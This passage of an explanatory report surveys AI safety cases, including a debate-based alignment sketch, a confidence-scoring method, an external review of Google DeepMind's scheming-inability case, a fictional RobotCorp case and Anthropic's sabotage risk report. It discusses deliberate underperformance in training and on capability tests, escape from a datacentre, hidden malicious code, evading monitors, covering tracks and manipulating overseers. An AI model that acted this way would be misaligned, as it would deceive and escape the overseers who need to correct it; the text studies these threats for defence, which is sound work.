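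Buhl and colleagues divided the safety case into four components instead of steps: top claim, argument, evidence and scope. The argument has to establish completeness, and reviewers must check that its narrower claims "collectively imply" the top claim.

AI companies publish safety frameworks that typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a developer shows that a model is below every threshold, it has shown only that it followed its own framework. Buhl and colleagues require a further argument, which a list of requirements doesn't provide, that systems below those thresholds are safe enough to deploy as the developer intends.

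Their example doesn't supply that argument, and they don't claim that the example would be sufficient. It relies on a report to identify the risks and on experts to choose the thresholds. They also point out that capabilities are far from the only source of risk, since an AI could malfunction somewhere important.

Of the four components, scope may help most with completeness. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk separately when anyone can use a system for almost anything, so they suggest developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications.

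### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) covers a very narrow application. An AI company uses an agent, somewhat better than people at AI research, in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send in a question, the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model, which answers the developers' questions but can't run code, needs a separate argument.

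The top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting. However, its work may be too advanced for people to check, so they can't simply reward it for good answers.

The developers therefore train it through debate. One copy of the model defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another copy estimates the probability of each. They then break down one disputed claim at a time until they reach a claim small enough for a human judge, or a model imitating a human judge, to decide. The developers hope that honest answers will earn the most reward.

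The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit.
4. An agent with an error rate below that limit can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

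The first three claims establish that the agent has a low error rate. The fourth is that a low error rate is enough for safety. If all four are true, the top claim follows. Developers can easily leave a claim like the fourth unstated, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues make it one of the main claims and argue for it separately.

The fourth claim rests on a list of three ways the agent could do serious harm: writing false research papers, hiding malicious code in what it sends out, or escaping from the datacentre. A side-claim is that there are no others. The setting supports this, because an offline agent can affect the world only through what leaves the datacentre, either its output or the agent itself. The output consists of papers and whatever the agent hides among them.

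This division is nearly complete, but it omits accurate papers that could do harm, for instance by persuading the company to give the agent internet access. Persuasion of this kind is mentioned as a danger from the second copy, but it isn't among the three threats from the agent.

### Why the setting has to tolerate errors

The sketch works through only one of the three threats, false research. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, no more than 1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage would take 30 bad actions. The agent then takes at most 10 bad actions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every error is part of a plan, but 10 are still too few for the sabotage to succeed.

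If a single bad action could cause a disaster, the same calculation would require an error rate below 1 in 1,000. For an agent that took a million actions, the rate would have to be below 1 in a million. The sketch is therefore limited to what the researcher Paul Christiano calls low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage.

The third claim needs this limit too, because training during use corrects the agent only after it has made a mistake. If one decision can cost at most $1,000 and the developers retrain the agent after every 100 decisions, the agent can lose at most $100,000 before they correct it. But the correction comes too late if a single decision can cost $10 billion. The developers would then need evidence that the agent wasn't just pretending to be honest during training.

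Even in a low-stakes setting, the calculation also requires each run to be separate, because three runs working together would have the 30 bad actions they need. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues recognise this and rely on resetting the datacentre, though they note that the agent might interfere with the reset.

The error rate must also hold within every run. An agent that worked perfectly for 99 runs and got everything wrong in the hundredth would have an average error rate of 1%, but it would take 1,000 bad actions in that last run. Retraining prevents this only if the agent is retrained often enough during a run and the debates detect the errors.

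Buhl, Pfau and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. They hope developers could use less dangerous systems, under careful conditions, to do the research needed to make later, more dangerous ones safe.

### Which of the conditions have support

The sketch is unusually explicit about its assumptions. It marks several of them as claims in the diagram and leaves a box blank where it lacks evidence.

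| Condition | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| The agent does not deliberately underperform in training | Several ideas for tests, but no reliable method |
| Nothing else is likely to stop training from reaching the right equilibrium | Blank |
| A debater can't win with a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find | A new form of debate that the authors expected to solve the problem |
| The judges have no large systematic errors | Proposed experiments, such as trial debates |
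| Small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the result of a debate | Blank |
| No other fault would make a full debate reach false conclusions | Red-teaming that a developer would have to carry out |

Deliberate underperformance in training, which researchers call exploration hacking, would undermine the first main claim. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, and a debater might know a strong argument against its own false answers but never use it. The debater's results would then stop improving, and the developers might conclude that it had reached the equilibrium. One proposed test is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it wasn't deliberately underperforming. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call the lack of a robust method for dealing with exploration hacking a major gap.

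Solving exploration hacking would not be enough to establish the first main claim, because the second condition in the table must also hold. Training might still get stuck on a pair of mediocre strategies, and the authors have no good evidence that it won't. They call their belief that exploration hacking is the main danger "mostly a hunch". This is a claim that a list of dangers is nearly complete, and it is one of the two claims with a blank box.

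The other blank box matters less for safety. When small changes in probability would alter the result, the new form of debate produces no answer, which makes the agent less useful but doesn't raise its error rate. The condition in this box may therefore be necessary for a useful research agent but not for a safe one.

The last condition in the table is about the ideal that debate is meant to imitate, in which judges would consider every possible argument and counterargument. Even this could reach a false conclusion, because a debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, as in Graydon's example of the Desert Bank. Each judge sees only one small claim and finds nothing wrong with it. Some other forms of debate catch such inconsistencies. The form in the sketch doesn't, but its authors hope to combine it with those that do.

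They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". The sketch therefore isn't a safety case that a company could use, but it shows researchers which results would improve it. For example, a proof that debate rewards honesty would support the second main claim but not the first.

### Putting numbers on the doubts

A company with a list of open doubts has to decide which to investigate first and how confident to be in the whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes an attempt to do both with Assurance 2.0. Its example is part of a template for arguing that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

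The claim in that template is that the AI poses no risk of new types of cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for citing evidence directly, with no argument connecting it to the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* supplies one by arguing that the company would notice a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, before the losses became too large. This breaks down into noticing the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting the AI down within another one. A side-claim is that there are no delays between these stages.

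Each of the three stages has evidence and a side-claim connecting the evidence to it. With the side-claim about delays, that makes seven elements. The example assigns them made-up probabilities:

| Element | Strength of the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revise the safety case | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shut the AI down | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No delays between stages | – | 0.8 |

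If the elements are independent, multiplying the confidence in each gives a confidence of about 0.17 in the seven-day limit. The floor formula for P(safe) adds the doubts instead. They total 1.5, which puts the floor below zero, so the formula can't rule out any probability. For either method to give 95% confidence, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3%, and a complete safety case would have many more elements.

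A developer can get a higher number by leaving something out. If the developer forgot the side-claim about delays, the product would rise from 0.17 to 0.22, although the argument would be worse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a version of this problem, in which a more thorough argument tends to get a lower score. The paper agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are mainly useful for comparing versions of an argument. Even then, both versions need to include the same side-claims.

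A safety case that uses probabilities needs a way to estimate them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

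The panel then estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the cyberattack template was to be correct. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the doubt that a model might scheme to hide its abilities. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, so the procedure is repeatable. This doesn't show that it is accurate, since copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. The seven estimates are also too close together to help much in deciding which doubt to investigate first.

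For that decision, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends starting with doubts about the logic of the argument, such as whether a breakdown is complete, and then those that might require large changes to the system. The developer ranks the rest with a formula, which with equal weights is

priority = (probability that the doubt is correct + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

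One doubt in the example is that attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, which scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38. Another is that managers under commercial pressure might not shut the AI down, which scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. The first score is higher, so the company should look into detection first.

This formula's weakness is that it adds the two quantities. A doubt that is 90% likely to be correct but makes no difference to the conclusion, and takes the same effort as the first doubt, would score 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and rank above both earlier doubts. Giving more weight to the gain in confidence would reduce this problem.

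A missing condition gets no score if nobody has noticed it. The same report includes a checklist meant to help developers find some of these conditions. One item, for example, is to include at least one threat not discussed in the literature.

Unknown attacks also make some residual doubts hard to assess. If the company isn't sure that it would notice a new type of attack, Assurance 2.0 allows it to accept that doubt after assessing the risk. But to do so, it would have to estimate the damage from an attack that nobody has thought of. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests arguing instead that the damage would be tolerable whatever the attack was. The payment assistant's separate bank account limited the damage in this way, but limiting the damage from cyberattacks is much harder.

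### Starting from the hazards

Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases start in the wrong place, with a finished model and the argument that it is safe to release because the developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, but they base their argument that an aircraft is safe on the decisions they made throughout its design, rather than on the fact that it didn't crash in tests.

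In established practice, engineers begin with the hazards. They remove the ones they can, make the others less likely or less severe, and keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service.

This criticism fits Clymer and colleagues fairly well because, although they list unacceptable outcomes near the start, they focus on deployment decisions. It fits Buhl and colleagues' 2024 paper less well, because they recommend building the safety case while designing the system and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this recommendation but consider the discussion of it too brief.

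The debate sketch is a partial exception, since its first three main claims are about training. But it starts from a training method and examines what that method could guarantee. Hazards appear only under the fourth claim, and the sketch works through one of the three.

Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events below this goal: deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims, and the capability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer gives evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

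For example, the reasoning about weapons might go as follows. The training data contains information relevant to weapons, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer therefore trains the model on people's preferences, partly so that it refuses dangerous requests. This doesn't always work, so the developer also trains it to reason about its safety rules before answering. Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

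The argument covers the whole life of the system, which is an improvement on testing a finished model. But ruling out the two hazards isn't enough to establish the top goal. If criminals used the AI to shut down a country's power grid, both branches of the argument could still hold, because the AI hadn't deceived its developers and nobody had built one of the listed weapons. More work on the two branches would not reduce that risk.

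Feakins and colleagues present the argument as a basic illustration and describe its hazards as "two of many", so they don't claim that it is complete. Still, if a company copied the diagram, its argument would have the same gap as the payment assistant's diagram, because no box contains the claim that the list of hazards is complete. The simplest repair is to narrow the goal to catastrophes that involve deceptive alignment or those weapons.

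To keep the broad goal, the developer would have to add the missing claim and support it. That would be hard because, as Feakins and colleagues say, it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify for frontier AI. AI developers do not yet have an established safety standard like the one car makers can rely on.

The controls can also create new hazards. In the weapons example, Feakins and colleagues note that training on people's preferences may make a model more sycophantic, and that the person responsible may choose to accept this. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because of sycophancy, but nothing in the diagram would prompt a developer to check for it.

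A developer can both list hazards and argue from what a model can't do. In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues kept an inability argument about scheming, but placed it within a breakdown of the ways harm could arise and added controls. If the inability argument fails, a reviewer can see which kinds of harm it was supposed to rule out and which controls remain.

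## An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

The inability argument in the RobotCorp case came from a real safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined DeepMind's safety case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

According to the reviewers, the top claim is that the model, as Google uses it internally, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two premises support this:

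1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Google DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and threat modelling, and the second with tests on which the model did badly. If both premises are true, the top claim follows, but the reviewers questioned both.

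The first premise depends on how well people watch the AI. According to the reviewers, the reasoning is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. If nobody were watching, the AI could do harm without any stealth. Clymer and colleagues count an argument as an inability argument only if the AI would be harmless even on unmonitored servers, so by their definition this is at least partly a control argument.

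### How the review worked

Six people used Assurance 2.0 to review the case, each spending about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Later, two of them each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters and then criticised the other's work. Because authors tend to look for confirmation of their own claims, the team tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

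The reviewers also had to fill gaps in the case. It didn't define severe harm, so they set the threshold at losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. It didn't describe the system in use either, so they modeled one with eleven components, including the AI's memory, its tools, its monitors and the people who approve its work. By their account, Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven, the language model.

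The reviewers' final list has 20 defeaters. Google DeepMind had already published ten of them, including that an AI might act too fast for its overseers, that it might get more chances to do harm than an employee does, and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight. Several of those ten cast doubt on how much stealth an AI would need, but none cast doubt on whether it would need situational awareness, which the reviewers questioned themselves.

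Google DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable. Assurance 2.0 requires a developer to do both before leaving a residual doubt.

### Harm without both capabilities

The case cited two papers as evidence that experts agree on the need for situational awareness. The reviewers found that one supports only the narrower claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness. The other also describes failures that require none, such as an AI exploiting flaws in how its developers score it. The case also promised threat modelling and examples to show that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they considered an intuitive analogy.

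They also looked for counterexamples and chose two software failures.

The first was at CrowdStrike, a company whose security software runs on its customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a February 2024 version of the software introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. The tests didn't reveal the mismatch because every test rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July the company sent out a rule that did check the 21st field, and computers crashed when the program tried to read the missing value. An automatic validator had passed the rule because it was also designed for 21 values, and CrowdStrike had not released the rule in stages.

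Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Gorelick (2024) reports an insurer's estimate that it cost Fortune 500 companies about $5.4 billion, and Wells (2024) gives an estimate of £1.7 to £2.3 billion for the British economy.

The second failure was at Knight Capital, a trading firm. The SEC (2013), which regulates US markets, found that the firm had left a defective, unused function in the software that sent its orders to market. In 2012 a faulty installation of new code activated the function. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

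The SEC found that Knight Capital's review had largely listed the firm's existing controls and checked that they worked, when it should have considered how the software might malfunction. The firm neglected to consider whether those controls were sufficient.

In the reviewers' view, neither the Knight Capital loss nor the CrowdStrike outage required exceptional skill at deception. In each case, a single change caused the harm because the people who made it had access to a critical system and ordinary controls failed. But Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds that threshold if the estimates are roughly right, but it might not meet the standard that Shah and colleagues use elsewhere at Google DeepMind, which is harm serious enough to damage humanity as a whole.

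The reviewers also wrote three scenarios in which an employee makes a mistake, such as giving an AI too much access or checking its work too little, and the AI then causes severe harm. For each scenario, they listed the capabilities the AI would need. They classed stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary in all three, so the harm could happen even if the tests had correctly shown that the model lacked both. The reviewers considered all three scenarios moderately plausible without further safeguards. This is only the judgement of the people who invented the scenarios, but it concerns AI, unlike the two real failures.

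### One missing capability or two

Two of the 20 defeaters concern a model that has only one of the two capabilities. A stealthy model might not need situational awareness, because its instructions may already contain the information it needs. A situationally aware model without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or do harm openly if the people around it approved. To address both defeaters, the reviewers recommend replacing the "or" in Google DeepMind's argument with "and", so that the argument requires the model to lack both capabilities.

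Let H stand for severe harm, S for top human-level stealth and A for situational awareness. The original argument is

If H, then S and A. Not S, or not A. Therefore, not H.

The revised argument would be

If H, then S or A. Not S, and not A. Therefore, not H.

Both are valid. The revised version makes a weaker assumption about how harm happens, but it requires more from the tests. The table goes through every combination of the two capabilities:

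| Has S | Has A | Passes the original rule | Passes the revised rule | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Any |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Harm that needs only stealth, or neither capability |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | Harm that needs only awareness, or neither capability |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Harm that needs neither capability |

The revised rule rejects models with just one of the capabilities, which the original rule would approve. But a model that lacks both capabilities passes either rule and could still cause harm that requires neither. All three of the reviewers' scenarios involve such harm, so their revision doesn't cover them, and no rule about these two capabilities could. The developer would have to narrow the top claim or argue separately about the other routes to harm, as the reviewers also recommend.

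The revised rule can be useful even if Google DeepMind is right that harm requires both capabilities. Suppose that after the tests there is still a 10% chance that the model is capable of stealth and a 10% chance that it has situational awareness. An argument that relies only on the stealth finding can show that the risk of harm is at most 10%. If the argument relies on both findings, and they are independent, it can show that the risk is at most 1%.

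The findings probably aren't independent, though. Barrett and colleagues point out that both rest on the same method, testing the model on tasks that stand in for real scheming. A model that deliberately did badly on one set of tasks would probably do badly on the other, so the risk could again be close to 10%.

### Whether accidents count against a claim about scheming

CrowdStrike's programmers weren't hiding anything, so it isn't obvious that we can learn much from their mistake about an AI that schemes. Whether we can depends on which claim Google DeepMind was making.

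The reviewers observe that the text of the case repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm "via scheming", and they recommend adding that limit to the top claim. But they also understood that the company had worded the top claim broadly on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the AI was scheming.

The broad claim covers harm caused by mistake. An AI could make CrowdStrike's error without stealth or situational awareness, so the outage is a good counterexample to the premise that severe harm requires both. If CrowdStrike's oversight counts as ordinary, the outage also contradicts the supporting premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind could reply that its own oversight is better, but the reviewers found no description of it detailed enough to check.

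The narrower claim is that an AI can't cause severe harm *by scheming* without both capabilities. Scheming is covert by definition, so an accident can't be a counterexample. The outage can still be evidence about how much stealth a schemer would need, because it shows that a single approved change can do enormous damage. Checks that fail to catch a harmful change made by accident would also fail to catch the same change made on purpose.

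That evidence is weaker than it looks, because there may be many more accidental faults than attempts at sabotage. Suppose a company's programmers accidentally write 1,000 dangerous faults a year and its checks catch 999 of them. The company has a disaster every year, but an AI that deliberately wrote one fault of the same kind would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it past the checks. If the company caught the fault and recognised it as sabotage, the AI would get no second chance. But if the company took each fault for an honest mistake, the AI could try 1,000 times and would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

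So a schemer would need either unusual skill at avoiding the checks or overseers who can't tell sabotage from error. One of the reviewers' defeaters is that overseers may lack the context to tell, and one of Google DeepMind's is that an AI may get more opportunities than a person and therefore need less stealth. Together with the outage, these are good reasons to doubt that a schemer would need "top human-level" stealth, but they don't show that it could succeed without any.

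The reviewers mention a better example in passing, the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 closing unauthorised bets that one of its traders had deliberately hidden. The bank had ordinary oversight in place, and the loss was well above the reviewers' threshold. But the trader had earlier worked in a department that processed trades and knew how the bank checked them, so the example supports the view that such harm requires something like situational awareness, even if it doesn't require exceptional stealth.

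The three scenarios have the same limitation as the outages. They begin with an employee's mistake, and an AI that doesn't conceal its aims isn't scheming. Google DeepMind could exclude these scenarios and keep its argument by adding "by scheming" to the top claim. But the safety case would no longer support the conclusion that the model is safe to use, because that conclusion also requires an argument about mistakes.

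### How much the tests show

For the second premise, Google DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Of the remaining two, one involved a broken tool and the other information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests of situational awareness.

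The number of independent tests makes a large difference to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model with situational awareness would still fail half of all independent tests, perhaps because it gives up easily, while a model without awareness would fail every one. If eleven tests were independent, an aware model would fail them all only once in 2,048 times, so eleven failures would favour the hypothesis that the model lacks awareness by 2,048 to 1. If the eleven tests amounted to only three independent ones, the same eleven failures would favour it by 8 to 1.

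The tests also took place mostly within single sessions, whereas in real use a model may learn about its situation gradually from its memory, its tools and documents people give it. The reviewers add that the tests measure only behaviour, so a model that was aware of its situation but chose not to act on it would get the same score as one that was unaware. This is the difficulty behind Santos-Grueiro's theorem that behaviour in tests can't single out an aligned model.

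The reviewers considered two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get past a monitor. A third tested long-term planning as much as stealth. They thought the other two gave, if anything, weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models influenced people's decisions without their noticing 35% to 56% of the time. Barrett and colleagues also note that the comparison with human performance counted against the claim on two of the five tests, and that the human results were noisy.

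The reviewers graded the evidence as strong, moderate, weak, neutral or contrary. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do what these tests asked. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. The top claim requires this second claim to be true.

Two of the six reviewers graded the tests. They said grading made them think carefully about the evidence, but that the results were "not directly useful". They didn't use numerical probabilities because these would have been too subjective and because the tests overlapped. The grades are therefore informed opinions, and another pair of reviewers might grade a test differently. Others can more easily confirm that nine of the tests share a pattern, because Google DeepMind published the tests.

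### The counter-cases

The reviewers listed doubts and combined some of them into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case hasn't established its conclusion, not that the model will cause severe harm.

The reviewers' first objection is that the tests can't support the top claim. Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model might deliberately underperform on them but did nothing to rule this out. The reviewers offer no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did so, but in a safety case the developer has to address the possibility.

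This counter-case also uses a very demanding standard. The reviewers write that systems capable of severe harm typically require a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing alone can't demonstrate. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion tests without a failure, even if each test were an independent sample of real use. Showing RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Sixteen tests fall far short of both, so the objection holds even at RobotCorp's looser figure.

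The second counter-case is that nobody has shown human oversight works on AI. AI can produce more output than people can read, and many copies can share the same fault. People also get tired, ignore repeated alerts and trust a system more as it does well. If an AI helps write its own monitors, oversight may stop being an independent safeguard.

The third is that evidence about a model isn't enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it. For example, test results may not apply to the next version if nobody controls which changes require new tests. Google DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors within four months. The reviewers point out that during that time its engineers would be working to improve situational awareness and planning, because these make an AI more useful, even though the safety case relies on these abilities being limited.

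### What one review can establish

The review gives good reasons to reject the inference from "this model lacks stealth or situational awareness" to "this model can't cause severe harm". One credible route to severe harm that requires neither ability is enough to refute it. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so the review doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

The reviewers also held the case to a standard that Google DeepMind may not have been trying to meet. They applied the requirements for a decision to deploy a model, but couldn't tell whether the company had used the case for such a decision or meant it as exploratory research. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but in its later safety framework the company calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The case needs a full list of hazards if the company relied on it to release a model, but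 not if it was a sketch meant to start a discussion.

The reviewers praise Google DeepMind for setting out its argument, publishing its tests and admitting many of the case's weaknesses. They attribute the case's gaps to the state of the field and worry that public criticism could discourage other developers from publishing. A developer that published only a reassuring summary would have been much harder to criticise, so counting defeaters is a poor way to compare companies.

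It is less clear how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The reviewers had studied the method the week before they first read the case, and their initial doubts already included many of their later findings. Team members with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. An experienced group might have found most of the gaps just by reading carefully and talking to each other. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, also co-authored the method. To measure its contribution, somebody would have to give the same case to several teams and have only some of them use the method.

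When the reviewers returned to their initial doubts at the end, they found several that they hadn't developed. One was that the safety case treats each capability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model may have it in part. Another was that an AI doesn't need stealth if monitoring is ineffective, which bears directly on the first premise.

### A safety case that starts from the routes to harm

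In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues published their attempt to use Google DeepMind's argument for RobotCorp, the invented robotics company. The argument was a poor fit. It relied on Google's oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. RobotCorp's limit on financial losses was $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Many defeaters also remained unresolved.

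So Barrett and colleagues added a decomposition that divides harm from scheming into harm through the code that the agent writes for the robots and harm that the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems. For the robots' code, they kept the inability argument but added code checks and physical limits on the robots that no software can override. They expect to remove the inability argument from a later version.

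They also withdrew the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because it specified nothing measurable and so no result could have counted against it. They propose instead that RobotCorp plant harmful changes in the code and measure how many its checks catch. The checks must cover every change, use tools with different blind spots, examine changes both separately and together, and let the company suspend the agent and withdraw its code.

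A side-claim is that these properties are "jointly sufficient" for the checks to work as well as required, as long as no single fault can defeat two of them. Google DeepMind's case lacked this kind of claim. Barrett and colleagues list the possibility of a shared fault as an open, high-severity defeater.

Shared faults can make harm much more likely. Suppose the agent is certain to write dangerous code, the checks miss 1 dangerous change in 200, and the robots' physical limits fail to prevent harm 1 time in 200. The probability of harm from one such change is 1 in 40,000 if the two failures are independent, but 1 in 200 if the same fault always causes both.

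The draft's probability limits also don't add up. It allows a probability of 1 in 40,000 for all unacceptable harm from scheming, but it sets the same limit for harm through the robots' code alone, which leaves none of the allowance for harm to RobotCorp's own systems. The authors acknowledge that they haven't yet divided the allowance. Readers can notice the problem because the case gives a number for each route.

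The new decomposition has certainly improved the inability argument, but its list of routes to harm was still incomplete. Barrett and colleagues write that it has "remedied" the argument's failure to consider every route. They then compared it with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations, and found that they hadn't considered an AI that manipulates employees or one that gives an outsider access to RobotCorp's systems. Part of this gap was intentional, because RobotCorp had left deliberate human misuse to a separate safety case. Barrett and colleagues still suspect that in a real project the gap would point to a mistake in choosing which routes to study.

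The authors had no evidence yet that the new controls would work, so they changed the decision that the safety case had to support. RobotCorp's managers would no longer decide whether to deploy the agent, only whether to pay for more work on the controls. That decision was reversible and needed much less support. But the authors hadn't compared the cost of the work with its likely benefits, which even this smaller decision requires.

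The main aim of the project was to find out whether the person making such a decision understands the argument. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write down what they understand, what they don't, and whether the decision depends on what they don't understand. One team member, playing this role, wrote that they did not understand at all how RobotCorp had arrived at its limit of 1 in 10,000, and that the decision depended on it. Another was uneasy because the argument about oversight seemed so complete, and a well-built argument can make people feel that they understand it before they do.

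The statement would come with tests for the decision-maker. They might have to explain the argument without notes to a colleague, who must then be able to restate it. An expert might change one fact, such as how well the checks work, and ask them which claims become weaker. Or the expert might plant errors in the safety case for them to find. If one of the errors were a missing side-claim, this test could measure how well people notice when an argument's claims are insufficient. Barrett and colleagues designed the tests, but nobody has taken them yet.

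## Company risk reports and their reviewers

RobotCorp is fictional, but real AI companies publish arguments of this kind about models they are using. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its arguments in risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports, and has often agreed that the risk was low while objecting to Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

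### The argument of the 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. The report was a rehearsal, because Anthropic's safety policy did not yet require such a report for that model. It does not cover harm in which malicious people play a central role.

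The argument has five premises:

1. Nearly all the risk in scope passes through one of nine pathways, or through something similar that the same safeguards would stop.
2. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
3. On complex tasks, it can't reliably cover its tracks, even when told to.
4. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.
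5. For each pathway, these limits, together with monitoring and other obstacles, make a contribution to catastrophe unlikely.

Therefore, the risk is very low.

Premise 1 is the side-claim that the nine pathways are enough. Anthropic (2025) states this openly, calling the pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. It also says that premises 2 to 4 are not sufficient on their own, so it examines each pathway separately. Bowman (2025) likewise found in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that general arguments from capability, alignment and control were inadequate for current models.

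For each pathway, Anthropic asked how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the actions would be. Slowing safety research by doing poor work would take many small acts, so it would probably require stable goals, which the model lacks according to premise 4. Sabotaging a few important experiments would take skill that the model lacks according to premises 2 and 3. But leaking the company's secrets would take neither persistence nor skill. Anthropic was least able to rule out this pathway, but also considered it the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm.

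Anthropic said its conclusion relied on the model's limited capabilities, its lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. It warned that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk. The four supports are not independent, because Anthropic explained that the model's limits were often its reason for trusting simple monitoring and alignment tests to catch bad behaviour. The argument therefore depends more on premises 2 and 3 than it would if the four supports were independent.

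Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 2% chance that it could carry out a harmful plan if it did, and a 20% chance that nobody would stop it in time. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.02%. A more capable successor passes the same alignment tests, but the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that it could carry out such a plan. If nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.5%. But the tests and the monitoring are also less convincing for a model that might defeat them. If the reviewer therefore raises the chance of dangerous goals to 20% and the chance that nobody would stop the model to 60%, the risk is 6%, or 300 times the original figure.

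METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR rated the step from "each of the nine pathways is low-risk" to "the overall risk is low" as a separate claim and found at most minor problems with it. Its main disagreement was that the model could be reasoning in misaligned ways that the evaluations would not reveal, though METR thought this unlikely. METR also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which findings, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

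An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. Anthropic fixed some of the problems between the two versions, so the review improved the argument before anyone outside the two organisations read it.

### How the argument changed in 2026

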